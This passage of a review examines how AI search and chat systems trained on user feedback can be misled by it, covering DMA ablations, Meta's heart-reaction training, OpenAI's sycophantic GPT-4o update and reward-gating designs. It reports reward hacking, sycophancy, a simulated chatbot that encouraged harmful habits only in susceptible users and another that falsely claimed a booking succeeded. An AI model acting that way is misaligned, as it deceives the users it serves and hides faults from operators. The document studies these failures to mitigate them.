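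### What removing each level shows

To compare the three levels, the researchers removed one at a time and measured satisfaction again.

| System | Satisfaction | Loss compared with full DMA |
|---|---|---|
| Full DMA | 77.37% | – |
| Without document feedback | 73.29% | 4.08 points |
| Without response feedback | 68.70% | 8.67 points |
| Without list feedback | 65.32% | 12.05 points |
| Standard reranker | 62.11% | 15.26 points |

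Bai and colleagues conclude that list feedback is the most useful and document feedback the least. But the losses from removing each part of the system can't be shares of DMA's improvement, because they add up to 24.8 points and the whole improvement was 15.26. Removing one part also makes the others work less well.

Removing a level of feedback also removed a stage of training. Without list feedback, the ranking policy started from random scores, so PPO had to learn which documents were relevant to a query. Without response feedback, the system had no reward model and no PPO. Without document feedback, the student had one fewer model to imitate. The experiment therefore measures the value of three training stages, each with its own data, rather than the value of the information in each kind of feedback.

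This matters most for list feedback, because training on it could help even if users' verdicts contained no information. When users judge an answer good, the training targets follow the existing ranking. If most answers were judged good, the list stage would mainly have taught the policy to copy that ranking. That would be a far better starting point than random scores, but users' verdicts would have contributed little to it.

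Two further experiments could separate these explanations. One would keep the list stage but shuffle the verdicts among the lists, and the other would drop the list stage and start the policy from the standard reranker's scores. If satisfaction stayed near 77% in either case, the 12-point loss would have come mostly from the random start. A level with 100,000 examples may also look more useful than one with 5,000 just because it has more data, and the paper doesn't report how many examples each level supplied.

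The comparison of ways to merge the models has a similar gap. Distillation gave 77.34% satisfaction, compared with 72.79% for a simpler method that sorts by a weighted average of the larger models' scores. But the student is also trained to match a weighted average, so it is unclear why it should do 4.55 points better. The student may have had extra information about the list, or the simpler method may have suffered from combining scores on different scales. Speed probably doesn't explain the difference, because the judge read only the text of each session and couldn't tell how long users had waited.

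### How much fast updating added

Satisfaction was 77.54% with DMA's usual frequent updates and 76.21% with weekly updates, a loss of 1.33 points. The usual system's figure ranges from 77.34% to 77.54% across the comparisons, but the loss is several times larger than that variation. The researchers say the loss was greater when usage changed suddenly, such as in weeks with product releases, though they give no separate figures. Even with weekly updates, DMA was about 14 points ahead of the standard reranker, so most of its advantage didn't depend on frequent updates.

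*AIGQ* (2026) also provides evidence that fresh feedback helps. It describes a system that suggests searches to shoppers on Taobao, a Chinese shopping site. In a ten-day test with real users, updating the system daily from clicks improved its results. Suggesting searches is a different task from choosing sources for an answer, but both have to keep up with changes in what people want.

Frequent updates don't guarantee that a particular correction takes effect. *Feedback Adaptation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) distinguishes the delay before a correction changes the system's behaviour from how reliably the system then handles related questions. It finds that retraining-based methods must trade one off against the other. Its alternative, PatchRAG, stores corrected question-and-answer pairs and adds the relevant ones to the prompt, so a correction works immediately. However, the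 evidence comes from artificial feedback. A language model wrote the stored pairs from the documents themselves, so the test didn't include vague or mistaken users.

DMA only changes which existing information the model sees, so it also can't supply a fact that no document contains. If the company's documents all give the wrong date, reordering them won't help. *Iterate Until Retrieved* (2026) describes two customer-support assistants that add missing facts by turning users' corrections into short new entries for the retriever to find. A language model first checks whether the feedback contains a concrete fact that others could use. In a sample of 5,000 pieces of feedback, 42.3% did for the assistant that answers questions in a chat and 21.5% did for the one that suggests replies to support tickets. The new entry then has to compete for retrieval with the customer's existing documents, which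 typically number about 450,000.

### Results on public tests

Bai and colleagues also tested DMA on four public collections of questions, with the older model LLaMA2-7B writing the answers. The table shows how often the system's top answer was correct. The best competing method on all four was FILCO, which filters the retrieved text before the model writes.

| Collection | DMA | FILCO |
|---|---|---|
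| TriviaQA | 68.81% | 67.30% |
| HotpotQA | 33.92% | 32.70% |
| Natural Questions | 51.11% | 52.71% |
| WebQSP | 67.26% | 69.96% |

DMA came first on two collections and third on the other two. The researchers suggest that it suits conversation better than questions about fixed facts, and they classify TriviaQA and HotpotQA as conversational. But both collections consist of separate questions, not conversations, though HotpotQA's questions need facts from more than one article. The researchers also conclude that learning from users didn't damage the reranker's basic abilities, but they don't compare it with the same system before it learned from feedback, which they would need to do to show this.

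### Similar systems in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a replication of DMA, but two large companies have since described systems that share parts of its design. Baidu's system (Zhong and colleagues) also starts from verdicts on answers, but it labels each document separately and so avoids DMA's rule of dividing a verdict by position. It gained 4.8% in human comparisons, similar to the 4.2% Baidu gained by checking the claims in documents before using them. Neither figure is comparable with DMA's 15 points, because annotators at Baidu compared pairs of answers, while a model labelled whole sessions in the DMA trial.

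LinkedIn's system learns only from user feedback on single results. *Semantic Search At LinkedIn* (Borisyuk, Vasudevan and colleagues, 2026) describes a search engine for jobs and people that returns a ranked list and writes no answer. Like DMA, it trains specialised models and distils them into one fast ranker. One of these larger teacher models learns relevance from a language model that applies the company's written policy. The other learns from users' actions, which in job search include clicking, applying, saving a job and dismissing it.

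The table shows how closely the student matched its teachers in job search. The relevance score is a version of discounted cumulative gain, scaled so that 1 is a perfect ranking. The click score is the chance that the model rates a clicked result above an unclicked one, so random guessing would score 0.5.

| Model | Relevance | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher for that task | 0.948 | 0.677 |
| Student starting from a general language model | 0.909 | 0.657 |
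| Student starting from a model already trained on relevance | 0.915 | 0.670 |

Both LinkedIn student models learned from the same two teachers, and the one with the better starting point did better on both measures. The difference was modest, but even the weaker student started as a working language model. DMA's policy started with random scores when the researchers removed list feedback, so its starting point could have mattered much more. The LinkedIn students also did slightly worse than their teachers, as one would expect from smaller copies.

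To combine the signals, LinkedIn had to decide how much weight to give each one. When Borisyuk and colleagues gave clicks and applications most of the weight in training the teacher, its predictions of applications improved from 0.796 to 0.804, on the same scale as the click score, but its predictions of which jobs users would mark as a bad fit worsened from 0.928 to 0.914. In LinkedIn's people search, users follow or message someone much less often than they click, and ordinary training pushed the predicted probability of these rare actions towards zero. The engineers therefore trained each prediction only on searches where somebody had taken that action, which made the predicted probabilities for rare actions about five times higher on average without changing ranking quality. An AI search operator that combines many votes with a few comparisons of answers could face the same problem with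 the comparisons.

After launch, the share of poor matches among the top ten jobs fell by 46.88%, and the number of people using LinkedIn each day rose by more than 1.2%. LinkedIn replaced the retriever and the ranker at the same time, so these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from combining relevance with users' actions.

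## When measured feedback rises and users are served worse

DMA and LinkedIn's search engine each raised a number meant to reflect how well they served users. Such a number is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what users want, and training will raise it by any means that works, whether or not users benefit. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns more reward by exploiting flaws in the reward rather than by doing the task better.

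### Why more votes don't correct a biased vote

Some errors in feedback are random, such as when a user presses the wrong button or votes in a bad mood, and these cancel out across many users. If individual ratings of an answer scatter around its true quality with a standard deviation of 5 points, the average of 100 ratings is typically off by about 0.5 points, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.05. Systematic errors don't cancel out. If users consistently rate a charming answer above an equally useful plain one, a larger sample only measures the same mistake more precisely, and a system trained on the ratings learns to give charming answers.

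A small model shows how training makes this worse. Let an answer have a usefulness *u* and a pleasing style *s*, and let the effort available for both be limited, so that *u*² + *s*² can't exceed 100. Users benefit only from usefulness, but their votes reward both qualities equally:

benefit = *u*, proxy = *u* + *s*

The system starts with a usefulness of 8 and no style, and training always moves it in the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

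| Stage | Usefulness | Style | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.00 | 0 | 8.00 |
| Spare effort used up | 9.83 | 1.83 | 11.66 |
| End of training | 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |

At first the system can put more effort into both usefulness and style, so both improve. Once it has no more effort to add, the proxy can rise only if the system gives up usefulness for style, and the answers end up less useful than they were at the start. An operator watching the votes would see steady improvement throughout.

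A larger bias does more damage. If votes give style *w* times the weight of usefulness, training ends at a usefulness of 10 / √(1 + *w*²). The result is 9.7 when *w* is 0.25, well above the starting point, but only 4.5 when *w* is 2. Slightly biased votes can therefore still be worth training on.

The effort limit comes from *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), which studies proxies that leave out part of the true goal. In one example, a recommendation service's goal covers ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its proxy counts only the first two. With equal effort on all four, each scores 5. Maximising the proxy raises the first two to 7.07 each and leaves no effort for the others. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the true total falls from 20 to 14.1 if the other two scores can't go below zero.

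They prove more generally that when everything of value draws on a shared resource and a system maximises its proxy until it settles, whatever the proxy omits ends up at its lowest possible level. In AI search, the omitted quality could be the accuracy of details that voters don't check. The theorem assumes that training runs to completion and that accuracy competes for resources with whatever wins votes. In practice, operators stop earlier and penalise drift from the original model, and accurate answers are often popular, so the theorem describes a tendency more than it predicts an outcome.

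### Behaviour that reveals impulse

Behaviour can also mislead when users know exactly what they are getting. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares an online platform to a host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl. If the bowl had held salad, the host could more safely assume that the guest wanted more.

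Their model divides the user into an impulsive part and a deliberate part, and takes the deliberate part's view as the user's real preference. After each item, the deliberate part still wants more with probability *q*. Once it has had enough, impulse keeps the user going with probability *p* per item. An item that the deliberate part wants is worth *v*, and every item costs 1 in time that the user could have spent elsewhere. On average,

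items per session = 1 / (1 − *q*) + *p* / (1 − *p*)

net benefit = (*v* − 1) / (1 − *q*) − *p* / (1 − *p*)

The table sets *v* at 2 and compares two ways of doubling the length of a session.

| Content | *q* | *p* | Items per session | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds considered interest for longer | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Harder to stop | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 0 |

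The operator can't tell from session length which of these changes took place. If the content became any harder to stop consuming, the user's deliberate part would decide not to visit at all, and the operator would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

More compelling content can benefit users up to a point. If each item's value also rises by 0.8 × *p*, the net benefit grows from 5 to 6 as sessions lengthen from five items to six. It then shrinks, reaching zero when sessions average 13.6 items. The platform in this model tries to benefit its users and goes wrong only by treating their behaviour as their preference.

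Companies still use such measures. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes a production chat system, uses engagement as its main measure of success, counting both how many people use the system and how much active users use it. The argument applies less directly to search. A person who needs the opening date of a conference has little chance to overindulge and may be best served by a short visit. Impulse could matter more when each answer ends with an offer to continue.

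### Meta trains a chatbot on heart reactions

Meta tested training its Meta AI chatbot on reactions from users and published the gains and side effects in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The training signal was a heart reaction, which users attached to about 0.1% of messages.

The researchers chose hearts partly because they predicted retention, meaning that a new user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the chatbot. A rate of hearts ten percentage points higher on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention. The same difference in the thumbs-up rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the thumbs-down rate with 7% lower odds. The analysis adjusted for how many prompts people had sent on the first day, but it can't show that the answers made them return, because people who like a chatbot may be more likely both to give hearts and to come back.

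Meta then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict whether a message would get a heart. It scored a message that had received a heart above one that hadn't 85% of the time. Meta also used it to score ten versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores correlated at 0.95 with the changes in heart rate that Meta had measured when it tested those versions on users. Meta hadn't trained any of the ten directly for hearts, so this shows only that the reward model could rank ordinary chatbots, which is easier than guiding the training of a new one.

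For that training, the researchers combined three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and hearts. The chatbot wrote four responses to each prompt, and training favoured the one with the highest score, with a penalty for drift. The weights were always 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, but the weight for hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Meta randomly assigned users to the three resulting versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

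| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million prompts | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Change in hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Responses containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 95% interval for the larger gain is 19% to 37%, so training on hearts clearly produced more hearts. For the smaller gain, it is 0.7% to 19%. Both intervals are calculated as if prompts were independent, but one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

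Meta gives the falls in helpfulness as 4% and 16%. These percentages mean little, because the score follows the Bradley-Terry formula, fitted here to annotators' choices, and only differences between scores matter. The loss is real but smaller than "16%" suggests. The first and last versions differ by 0.25, and for two answers that far apart, the formula predicts that annotators would prefer the more helpful one about 56% of the time. For a gap of 0.07, it predicts 52%.

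### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation that had gone well, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The reward model learned that goodbyes and hearts go together, but not that a good conversation had led to both. Training against it therefore produced goodbyes even when the conversation had not gone well.

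In one of Meta's examples, the user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. The version with the most weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user's message was unclear. A follow-up question would usually serve the user better in that case, but both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many as the original.

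But the goodbyes explain little of the increase in hearts. They appeared in about 2% more of the responses in the last version than in the original. Even if each extra goodbye still earned twice the average number of hearts, they would have raised the total by only about 2%, compared with the 28% that Meta measured. A warmer tone probably contributed more. The responses became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, with almost no change in length, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Misplaced goodbyes are easy to count, but nobody measured whether the extra cheerfulness did users any good.

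The paper also gives no retention figures for the three versions. Hearts had predicted retention in ordinary use, but it is unknown whether more users came back when hearts increased.

### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

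OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of memory, fresher data and an extra reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the votes probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable responses. An earlier OpenAI statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

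The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about the effect of votes than Meta's experiment. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and hasn't published a test that removes the votes and keeps the other changes. It had also used votes in training before this update, so their presence alone can't be the whole cause. The change in the balance between rewards is a more likely cause.

According to OpenAI's account, it tried the update before release on a small number of users, who reacted favourably. Such tests track votes, choices between pairs of answers and patterns of use. A model trained partly to win votes should do well on a test that counts votes, so the test gave little independent evidence that the model was better. OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it because users seemed to like it. It has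 since said it will block a release over such problems even when user tests look good.

### Models that learn which users to mislead

Flattery works on many people, but some tactics work on only a few. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to identify those few. They simulated the users because testing harmful behaviour on real ones would have been costly and ethically doubtful. A small Llama model with safety training talked to language models that played the users and supplied the ratings. The researchers trained the Llama model on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

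In one setting, users discussed harmful habits with a chatbot acting as a therapist. When every user rewarded encouragement, the chatbot learned to encourage the habits. The researchers then had only 2% of users reward encouragement and the rest reward good advice. The chatbot learned to encourage the 2% and give the others good advice. It could tell them apart because each conversation began with a description of the user's character. The result held even when that description didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

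Training leads the model to encourage the susceptible 2% of users and advise the other 98% well, because treating everyone the same way would lose one group's approval. This is also hard to detect, since an operator who read 100 random conversations would expect to find only two with susceptible users. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored no differently from the original model. Adding safety examples to the training and filtering out harmful conversations only partly helped.

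In another setting, which didn't require gullible users, the chatbot tried to book a trip and the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users gave poor ratings when the chatbot admitted the failure, so it learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. When the researchers filtered out conversations with such lies, the chatbot learned to talk users out of the trip instead.

The researchers chose settings where they expected problems, and they acknowledge that one of the four was unrealistic. The experiments show that a model trained this way can learn to exploit susceptible users if they exist and can be identified from the conversation, but not how many real users would reward such behaviour.

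### How far the chat findings apply to search

Meta, OpenAI and Williams and colleagues all studied chat assistants, where people often look for company or support. Someone who asks a search system when SIGIR opens is less likely to reward warmth or react with a heart. But a search system can still do something similar to flattery by accepting an opinion or a mistake in the question. A traveller who asks why SIGIR opens on 15 July may prefer an answer that accepts the mistaken date to one that corrects it.

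A system can target particular users only if it knows something about them. It can learn little from a single query, so the risk should be greater in systems that remember earlier conversations or build a profile of each user.

The booking experiment applies most directly, because an AI search user doesn't see the retrieval, just as the simulated traveller didn't see the booking tool. If the retriever fails to find the official announcement, the system can admit this or write a confident answer from a poor source. Users who can't tell that the source is poor may well vote for the confident answer, and training on their votes would then discourage the system from admitting when a search has failed.

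The goodbye problem may also have an equivalent in search, because a reward model can learn to favor any feature that tends to accompany approval, and citations are an obvious candidate.

### Citations that win votes without supporting the answer

For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes on AI search from the public. Visitors to a website asked a question, saw answers from two unnamed systems side by side, and could vote for the better one. Between 18 March and 8 May 2025, the researchers collected about 24,000 conversations and 12,652 votes on 13 models. They fitted a Bradley-Terry model with added terms for features of the answers. A positive coefficient for a feature means that answers with more of it tended to win.

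| Feature of the answer | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| Length | 0.334 |
| Number of citations | 0.209 |
| Claims that the cited page supports | 0.29 |
| Claims whose cited page is irrelevant | 0.27 |

On the study's standardised scale, a one-unit lead in citations corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against an otherwise equal model, and a one-unit lead in length to about 58%. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, although a careful reader should have penalised them.

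The comparison of supporting and irrelevant citations covers only about 800 conversations and relies on a language model to classify the citations. The whole analysis is also correlational. A system that reads more pages may both cite more and answer better, so voters might be rewarding the better answer rather than the extra citations. One system, Sonar Pro, won 63.9% of its comparisons with a large amount of search material and 57.6% with a medium amount.

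In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) report the kind of experiment that Search Arena lacks. They showed 4,927 Americans answers to nine questions, mostly about public policy, and randomly varied the presentation while keeping the text the same. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones.

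The effect of references on trust was significant for only three of the nine questions, and trust in an experiment isn't the same as a vote in a product. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (2025), which studied the narrower question of how to display citations, found that the display had limited effects on credibility and satisfaction, though a permanent sidebar of sources made people agree more with the claims. Even so, Search Arena and the trust experiment found effects in the same direction, and people's clicking habits make the result plausible. The figure of about 1% from Chapekis and colleagues may be slightly low because they counted only clicks on the first three links in each AI Overview, but most readers evidently judge an answer without opening its sources.

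Li and Aral also tested coloured highlighting that showed how confident the system was in each part of the answer. The highlighting reduced trust, even when it marked some passages as highly certain. An operator who trained on approval could thus end up with more citations, fewer warnings, and users who are less able to spot a wrong date. Displaying votes can add to the problem. People trusted an answer more when told that a large share of users had found it helpful than when told that a small share had, although the researchers had chosen both numbers at random. A system that shows its vote counts therefore influences the votes it will later learn from.

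### Users' ratings of AI overviews in 2026

Only search companies can test such effects on ordinary searchers, and Li and Aral doubt that they will publish the results. But *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports on 6,589 searches on a commercial search engine, where a pop-up asked users to rate the AI overview from 1 to 5. Several of the researchers work at Baidu, but the paper doesn't name the search engine.

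They compared the ratings with scores from automatic methods. The correlations below come from 1,318 searches that the researchers had set aside for testing.

| What the method measures | Correlation with users' ratings |
|---|---|
| Whether the overview is faithful to its sources | 0.03 to 0.08 |
| Whether the overview is relevant to the query | 0.23 to 0.32 |
| Users' behaviour, with a conventional statistical model | up to 0.41 |
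| Users' behaviour, interpreted by a language model | 0.46 |

Users' satisfaction was thus almost unrelated to whether the overview was faithful to its sources, at least as these methods measured faithfulness. This may be partly because the methods are inaccurate, or because most overviews were faithful and left little variation to detect. A language model's rating of the overview's correctness correlated more strongly with satisfaction (0.29). But the model was given only the query and the overview, so its rating may have reflected how correct the text looked, much as a user's would.

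If satisfaction contains so little information about faithfulness, training on satisfaction can't be expected to improve faithfulness, but it won't necessarily reduce it either. By Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's reasoning, it would do so if checking sources competed with satisfying users, for instance if a careful overview had to be vaguer than a careless one. The study doesn't test this, because it predicts satisfaction and doesn't train a model to write answers that increase it.

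Simple rules about behaviour did worse, as expected, since clicks and reading time are ambiguous. A rule based on reading time reached a correlation of 0.29, and one based on clicks and reworded queries reached 0.18. In the researchers' best method, a language model reads the query, the overview and the pages the user saw, decides whether each action suggests satisfaction or dissatisfaction, and then predicts the rating.

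### What votes and return visits do reveal

User feedback can still be useful despite these problems. A correlation of 0.46 leaves about four-fifths of the variation in ratings unexplained, but it is higher than that of any method in the study that did not use behavioural data. After withdrawing its update, OpenAI still called votes a useful signal, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. When three experts reviewed 100 comparisons from Search Arena, they agreed with the users' votes 68% of the time, excluding ties, compared with 50% for random votes.

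Search Arena also includes a test without citations, in which Miroyan and colleagues entered Gemini 2.5 Pro in a general chat arena, once with web search and once without. Voters had no significant preference overall (143 votes for the version with search, 156 for the version without, and 245 ties), but on factual questions they significantly preferred the version with search. They noticed the better content without links to suggest it. Length also influenced votes less than half as much on factual questions as on questions in general, so votes on the simple lookups common in search may be less biased than votes on essays and plans.

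Evidence from products supports the same conclusion. *AIGQ* reports that Taobao's search suggestions, trained partly on clicks, increased orders by 10.3% and the share of users who returned within a week by 3.7%, so the company didn't gain clicks by driving shoppers away. These figures compare the whole new system with the old one, so they don't isolate the effect of training on clicks. An order is also a much firmer sign of value than any signal AI search users usually leave. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026) reports that users of RedNote's AI search skipped fewer answers and repeated fewer searches after the system was trained with a reward that combined several criteria.

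These findings show that feedback is informative about the answers systems already produce, but they do not show that it remains informative about the new answers that training finds. In the small model above, votes rewarded usefulness throughout, and training on them helped until the spare effort ran out. Meta's results fit this pattern. With a small weight on hearts, helpfulness fell slightly and the researchers saw no repetitive goodbyes. With three times that weight, helpfulness fell more and reward hacking was visible.

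In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits have an advantage over session length because the deliberate part of the user decides whether to come back. But a return shows only that the last visits seemed worthwhile. A user who gains 5 from each session and one who gains 1 both return, so an operator could cut the first user's benefit by four-fifths without lowering retention. Users may also return before they discover that an answer was wrong. The traveller with the wrong date for Padua may be back the next week to look for hotels, and would count as retained, but might not discover the error until arriving two days late.

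## Reward designs and checks meant to keep feedback tied to user interest

Votes, clicks and return visits do not show when a user is happy with a wrong answer, such as a traveller who was given the wrong date. Operators have tried to address this by changing how the reward combines approval with accuracy, or by checking the trained system against evidence not used in the reward.

### A sum, a constraint and a gate

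Suppose a reward combines accuracy and appeal, each scored from 0 to 1. The table shows how three answers about SIGIR's dates score under three reward designs. The weighted sum gives appeal 70% of the weight. The hard constraint rejects any answer with accuracy below 0.9 and scores the rest by appeal. The gate multiplies the two scores.

| Answer | Accuracy | Appeal | Weighted sum | Constraint | Gate |
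|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, right date | 1 | 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Charming, wrong date | 0 | 1 | 0.70 | Rejected | 0 |
| Charming, right date, one doubtful detail | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.87 | Rejected | 0.72 |

Under the weighted sum, the appealing answer with the wrong date scores higher than the plain one with the right date. The constraint prevents this, but it gives no extra reward for raising accuracy from 0.2 to 0.8. The gate rewards every gain in accuracy and gives appeal more weight as accuracy rises.

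Giving accuracy half the weight would also put the right date first, by 0.75 to 0.5, but a gate is still useful because training favours whichever reward is easiest to raise. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics with equal weights for accuracy, format and length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 out of 3 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090, because the model had learned to write short, well-formatted answers that were wrong.

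They also trained models to answer questions with citations, a task closer to search. With fixed weights, both correctness and citation quality improved on one collection of questions. On the other, citation quality rose from 39.0 to 44.6 out of 100, but correctness fell from 22.2 to 18.0. Their remedy still adds the rewards together but gives more weight to any reward that is lagging, unstable or no longer improving. In mathematics, average accuracy was 60.7% with this method and 37.5% with fixed weights, though compliance with the required format fell from 94% to 70%.

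Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) compared several rules in *Multi-Reward Hacking*. They trained models on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using fewer than 200 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

| Rule | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Equal sum | 22.0% | 9 |
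| Sum with 90% on correctness | 21.3% | 9 |
| Constraint | 22.2% | 9 |
| Reward only if correct and short | 21.9% | 9 |
| Gate | 58.1% | 175 |

Reducing the weight on brevity to 10% didn't help because the training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), scores answers relative to each other. The model writes several answers to each question, and GRPO scores each one by how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong and four of them are short. If brevity adds 0.1 to the reward, the average and standard deviation are both 0.05, so short answers score +1 and long ones −1. The scores would be the same if brevity added 0.5.

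The gate gives all eight answers zero, so the model learns nothing about brevity from that problem. It gives a correct answer half the full reward, or the full reward if the answer is also short. The half reward seems to matter, since training with the stricter rule, which gave long correct solutions nothing, also ended in nine-token guesses. *GDPO* (2026) reports that making an easy reward conditional on a hard one has a similar advantage over giving the hard one more weight.

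These mathematics experiments had an answer key. A search operator seldom has one, so its gate depends on how well it can estimate accuracy.

### RedNote's gate

RedNote built a gate into SearchLLM, the model that writes answers for its AI search. The design, which *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* set out in March 2026, uses 20 criteria. Nine are minimum requirements for factual grounding, basic quality and format. The other 11 concern usefulness, such as whether the main point comes first and whether the evidence covers what the user needs. The reward is

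reward = *B* × *U*

*B* = [product of (*s* + δ) / (1 + δ) over the *m* minimum requirements]^(1/*m*)

Here *U* is a weighted average of the usefulness scores, *s* is the score on one requirement, and δ is a smoothing constant that RedNote set at 0.01. *B* is a smoothed geometric mean. Without the smoothing, a single zero score would make *B* zero, and the calculation uses the logarithm of *B*, which is undefined at zero.

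If one requirement scores 0 and the rest score 1, *B* equals (0.01 / 1.01)^(1/*m*).

| Minimum requirements | Share of the reward left after one complete failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 6 | 46% |
| 9 | 60% |

The protection therefore weakens as the operator adds requirements. With RedNote's nine requirements, an answer that fails one but scores 0.9 for usefulness gets a reward of 0.54, more than an answer that meets all nine but scores only 0.5 for usefulness. The gate works better when one fault affects several scores. A wrong date in the opening sentence might fail the separate checks on the first sentence, individual claims and general knowledge, and those three failures would leave 21% of the reward.

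Leaving out the root would cut the reward to 1% after any complete failure. But nine scores of 0.95 would then give about 0.63 instead of 0.95, so small flaws and errors in scoring would add up. Using the lowest score as the gate would avoid both problems, but it would let the least reliable judge determine the result.

Simple rules check format and length, and a language model, DeepSeek-R1, judges the other 18 criteria. To calibrate the judges, RedNote used two groups of annotators. One group saw only the question and answer, as a user would. The other also saw the judge's reasoning and the evidence. Senior experts settled disagreements. The resulting system agreed with experts on 91.9% of checks for invented claims, compared with 52.9% for a more conventional reward model. Training can still exploit the remaining errors, and it may lead to kinds of answer that the judges assess less accurately.

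Users' feedback hardly entered the reward at all. The 500,000 training queries included some that had led to complaints, but judges scored the answers.

### What the gate added

The table compares the model before this training with two versions trained on the same criteria. One added up the scores using weights chosen by experts, and the other used the gate. Each figure is an average score from the reward system, where 1 is perfect.

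| Criteria | Before | Weighted sum | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual grounding | 0.918 | 0.971 | 0.984 |
| Basic quality | 0.968 | 0.991 | 0.988 |
| Format | 0.970 | 0.973 | 0.993 |
| Fit to the query | 0.917 | 0.964 | 0.996 |
| Use of evidence | 0.581 | 0.586 | 0.709 |
| Richness | 0.922 | 0.974 | 0.983 |
| Ease of use | 0.794 | 0.860 | 0.910 |

The final scores don't support the argument by RedNote's researchers that the weighted sum gains usefulness at the expense of the minimum requirements. The weighted sum improved all three groups of requirements and slightly beat the gate on basic quality. The gate did better overall, but the reason is unclear, since its largest advantage was in the use of evidence, which it doesn't specially protect. The scores also come from the system that both versions had learned to satisfy. In a blind comparison on 1,000 queries, human experts also preferred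 the gated model to the alternatives.

RedNote then tested the gated model on live traffic, with 10% of users in each group. Valid consumption, RedNote's term for the share of sessions in which people stayed on the answer for more than five seconds, rose by 1.03%. The rate at which people immediately reworded their query fell by 2.81%. The reward included neither behaviour, which makes the results more independent. But RedNote compared the gated model with the model before reinforcement learning, so the test can't show how much the gate contributed.

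A confidently worded wrong answer can also easily pass the five-second threshold. In one of RedNote's examples, the older model correctly named a plant disease but called it bacterial and recommended antibiotics, while the new one identified it as fungal. A gardener could have read either answer to the end. RedNote relies on a daily human audit of sampled answers to catch such errors. It says that serious failures remained minimal but gives no figure.

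### Perplexity's rule

Perplexity described its reward in posts on X, which PulseAugur's *Perplexity details research on SFT+RL pipeline for accurate, efficient AI answers* reproduces. The reward combines correctness, preference and efficiency, but "Preference only counts when the answer is correct," so an incorrect answer earns nothing for preference, however well written it is. The company says this is meant to stop the model from learning to write wrong answers that sound better.

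The posts don't give a formula or explain how Perplexity checks correctness, what happens to partly correct answers, or whether "preference" means users' votes or a model's predictions. Perplexity says Qwen models trained this way matched or beat GPT models on factuality at lower cost, but that compares whole systems, not ways of combining rewards. According to traeai, which reposted the 22 April 2026 announcement, the model was already answering a significant share of Perplexity's daily queries.

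Either kind of gate can stop approval from offsetting an error that the checker recognises. It can't help when the checker is wrong too, as when Baidu's model-based checks accepted a false claim that many pages repeated. Operators need evidence from outside the reward to catch such errors.

| Check | Can catch | Can miss | Where it has evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several behaviours combined | A misleading single signal | Errors that users don't notice | Twitter notifications |
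| Surveys | The views of people who never vote | Errors that users don't notice | Video feeds, and AI overviews for measurement |
| Delayed ratings | Errors that become clear later | Harm that users never trace to the answer | Simulated advice chatbots |
| Expert audits | Errors that users like | Rare failures and users' private aims | RedNote's AI search, on sampled answers |
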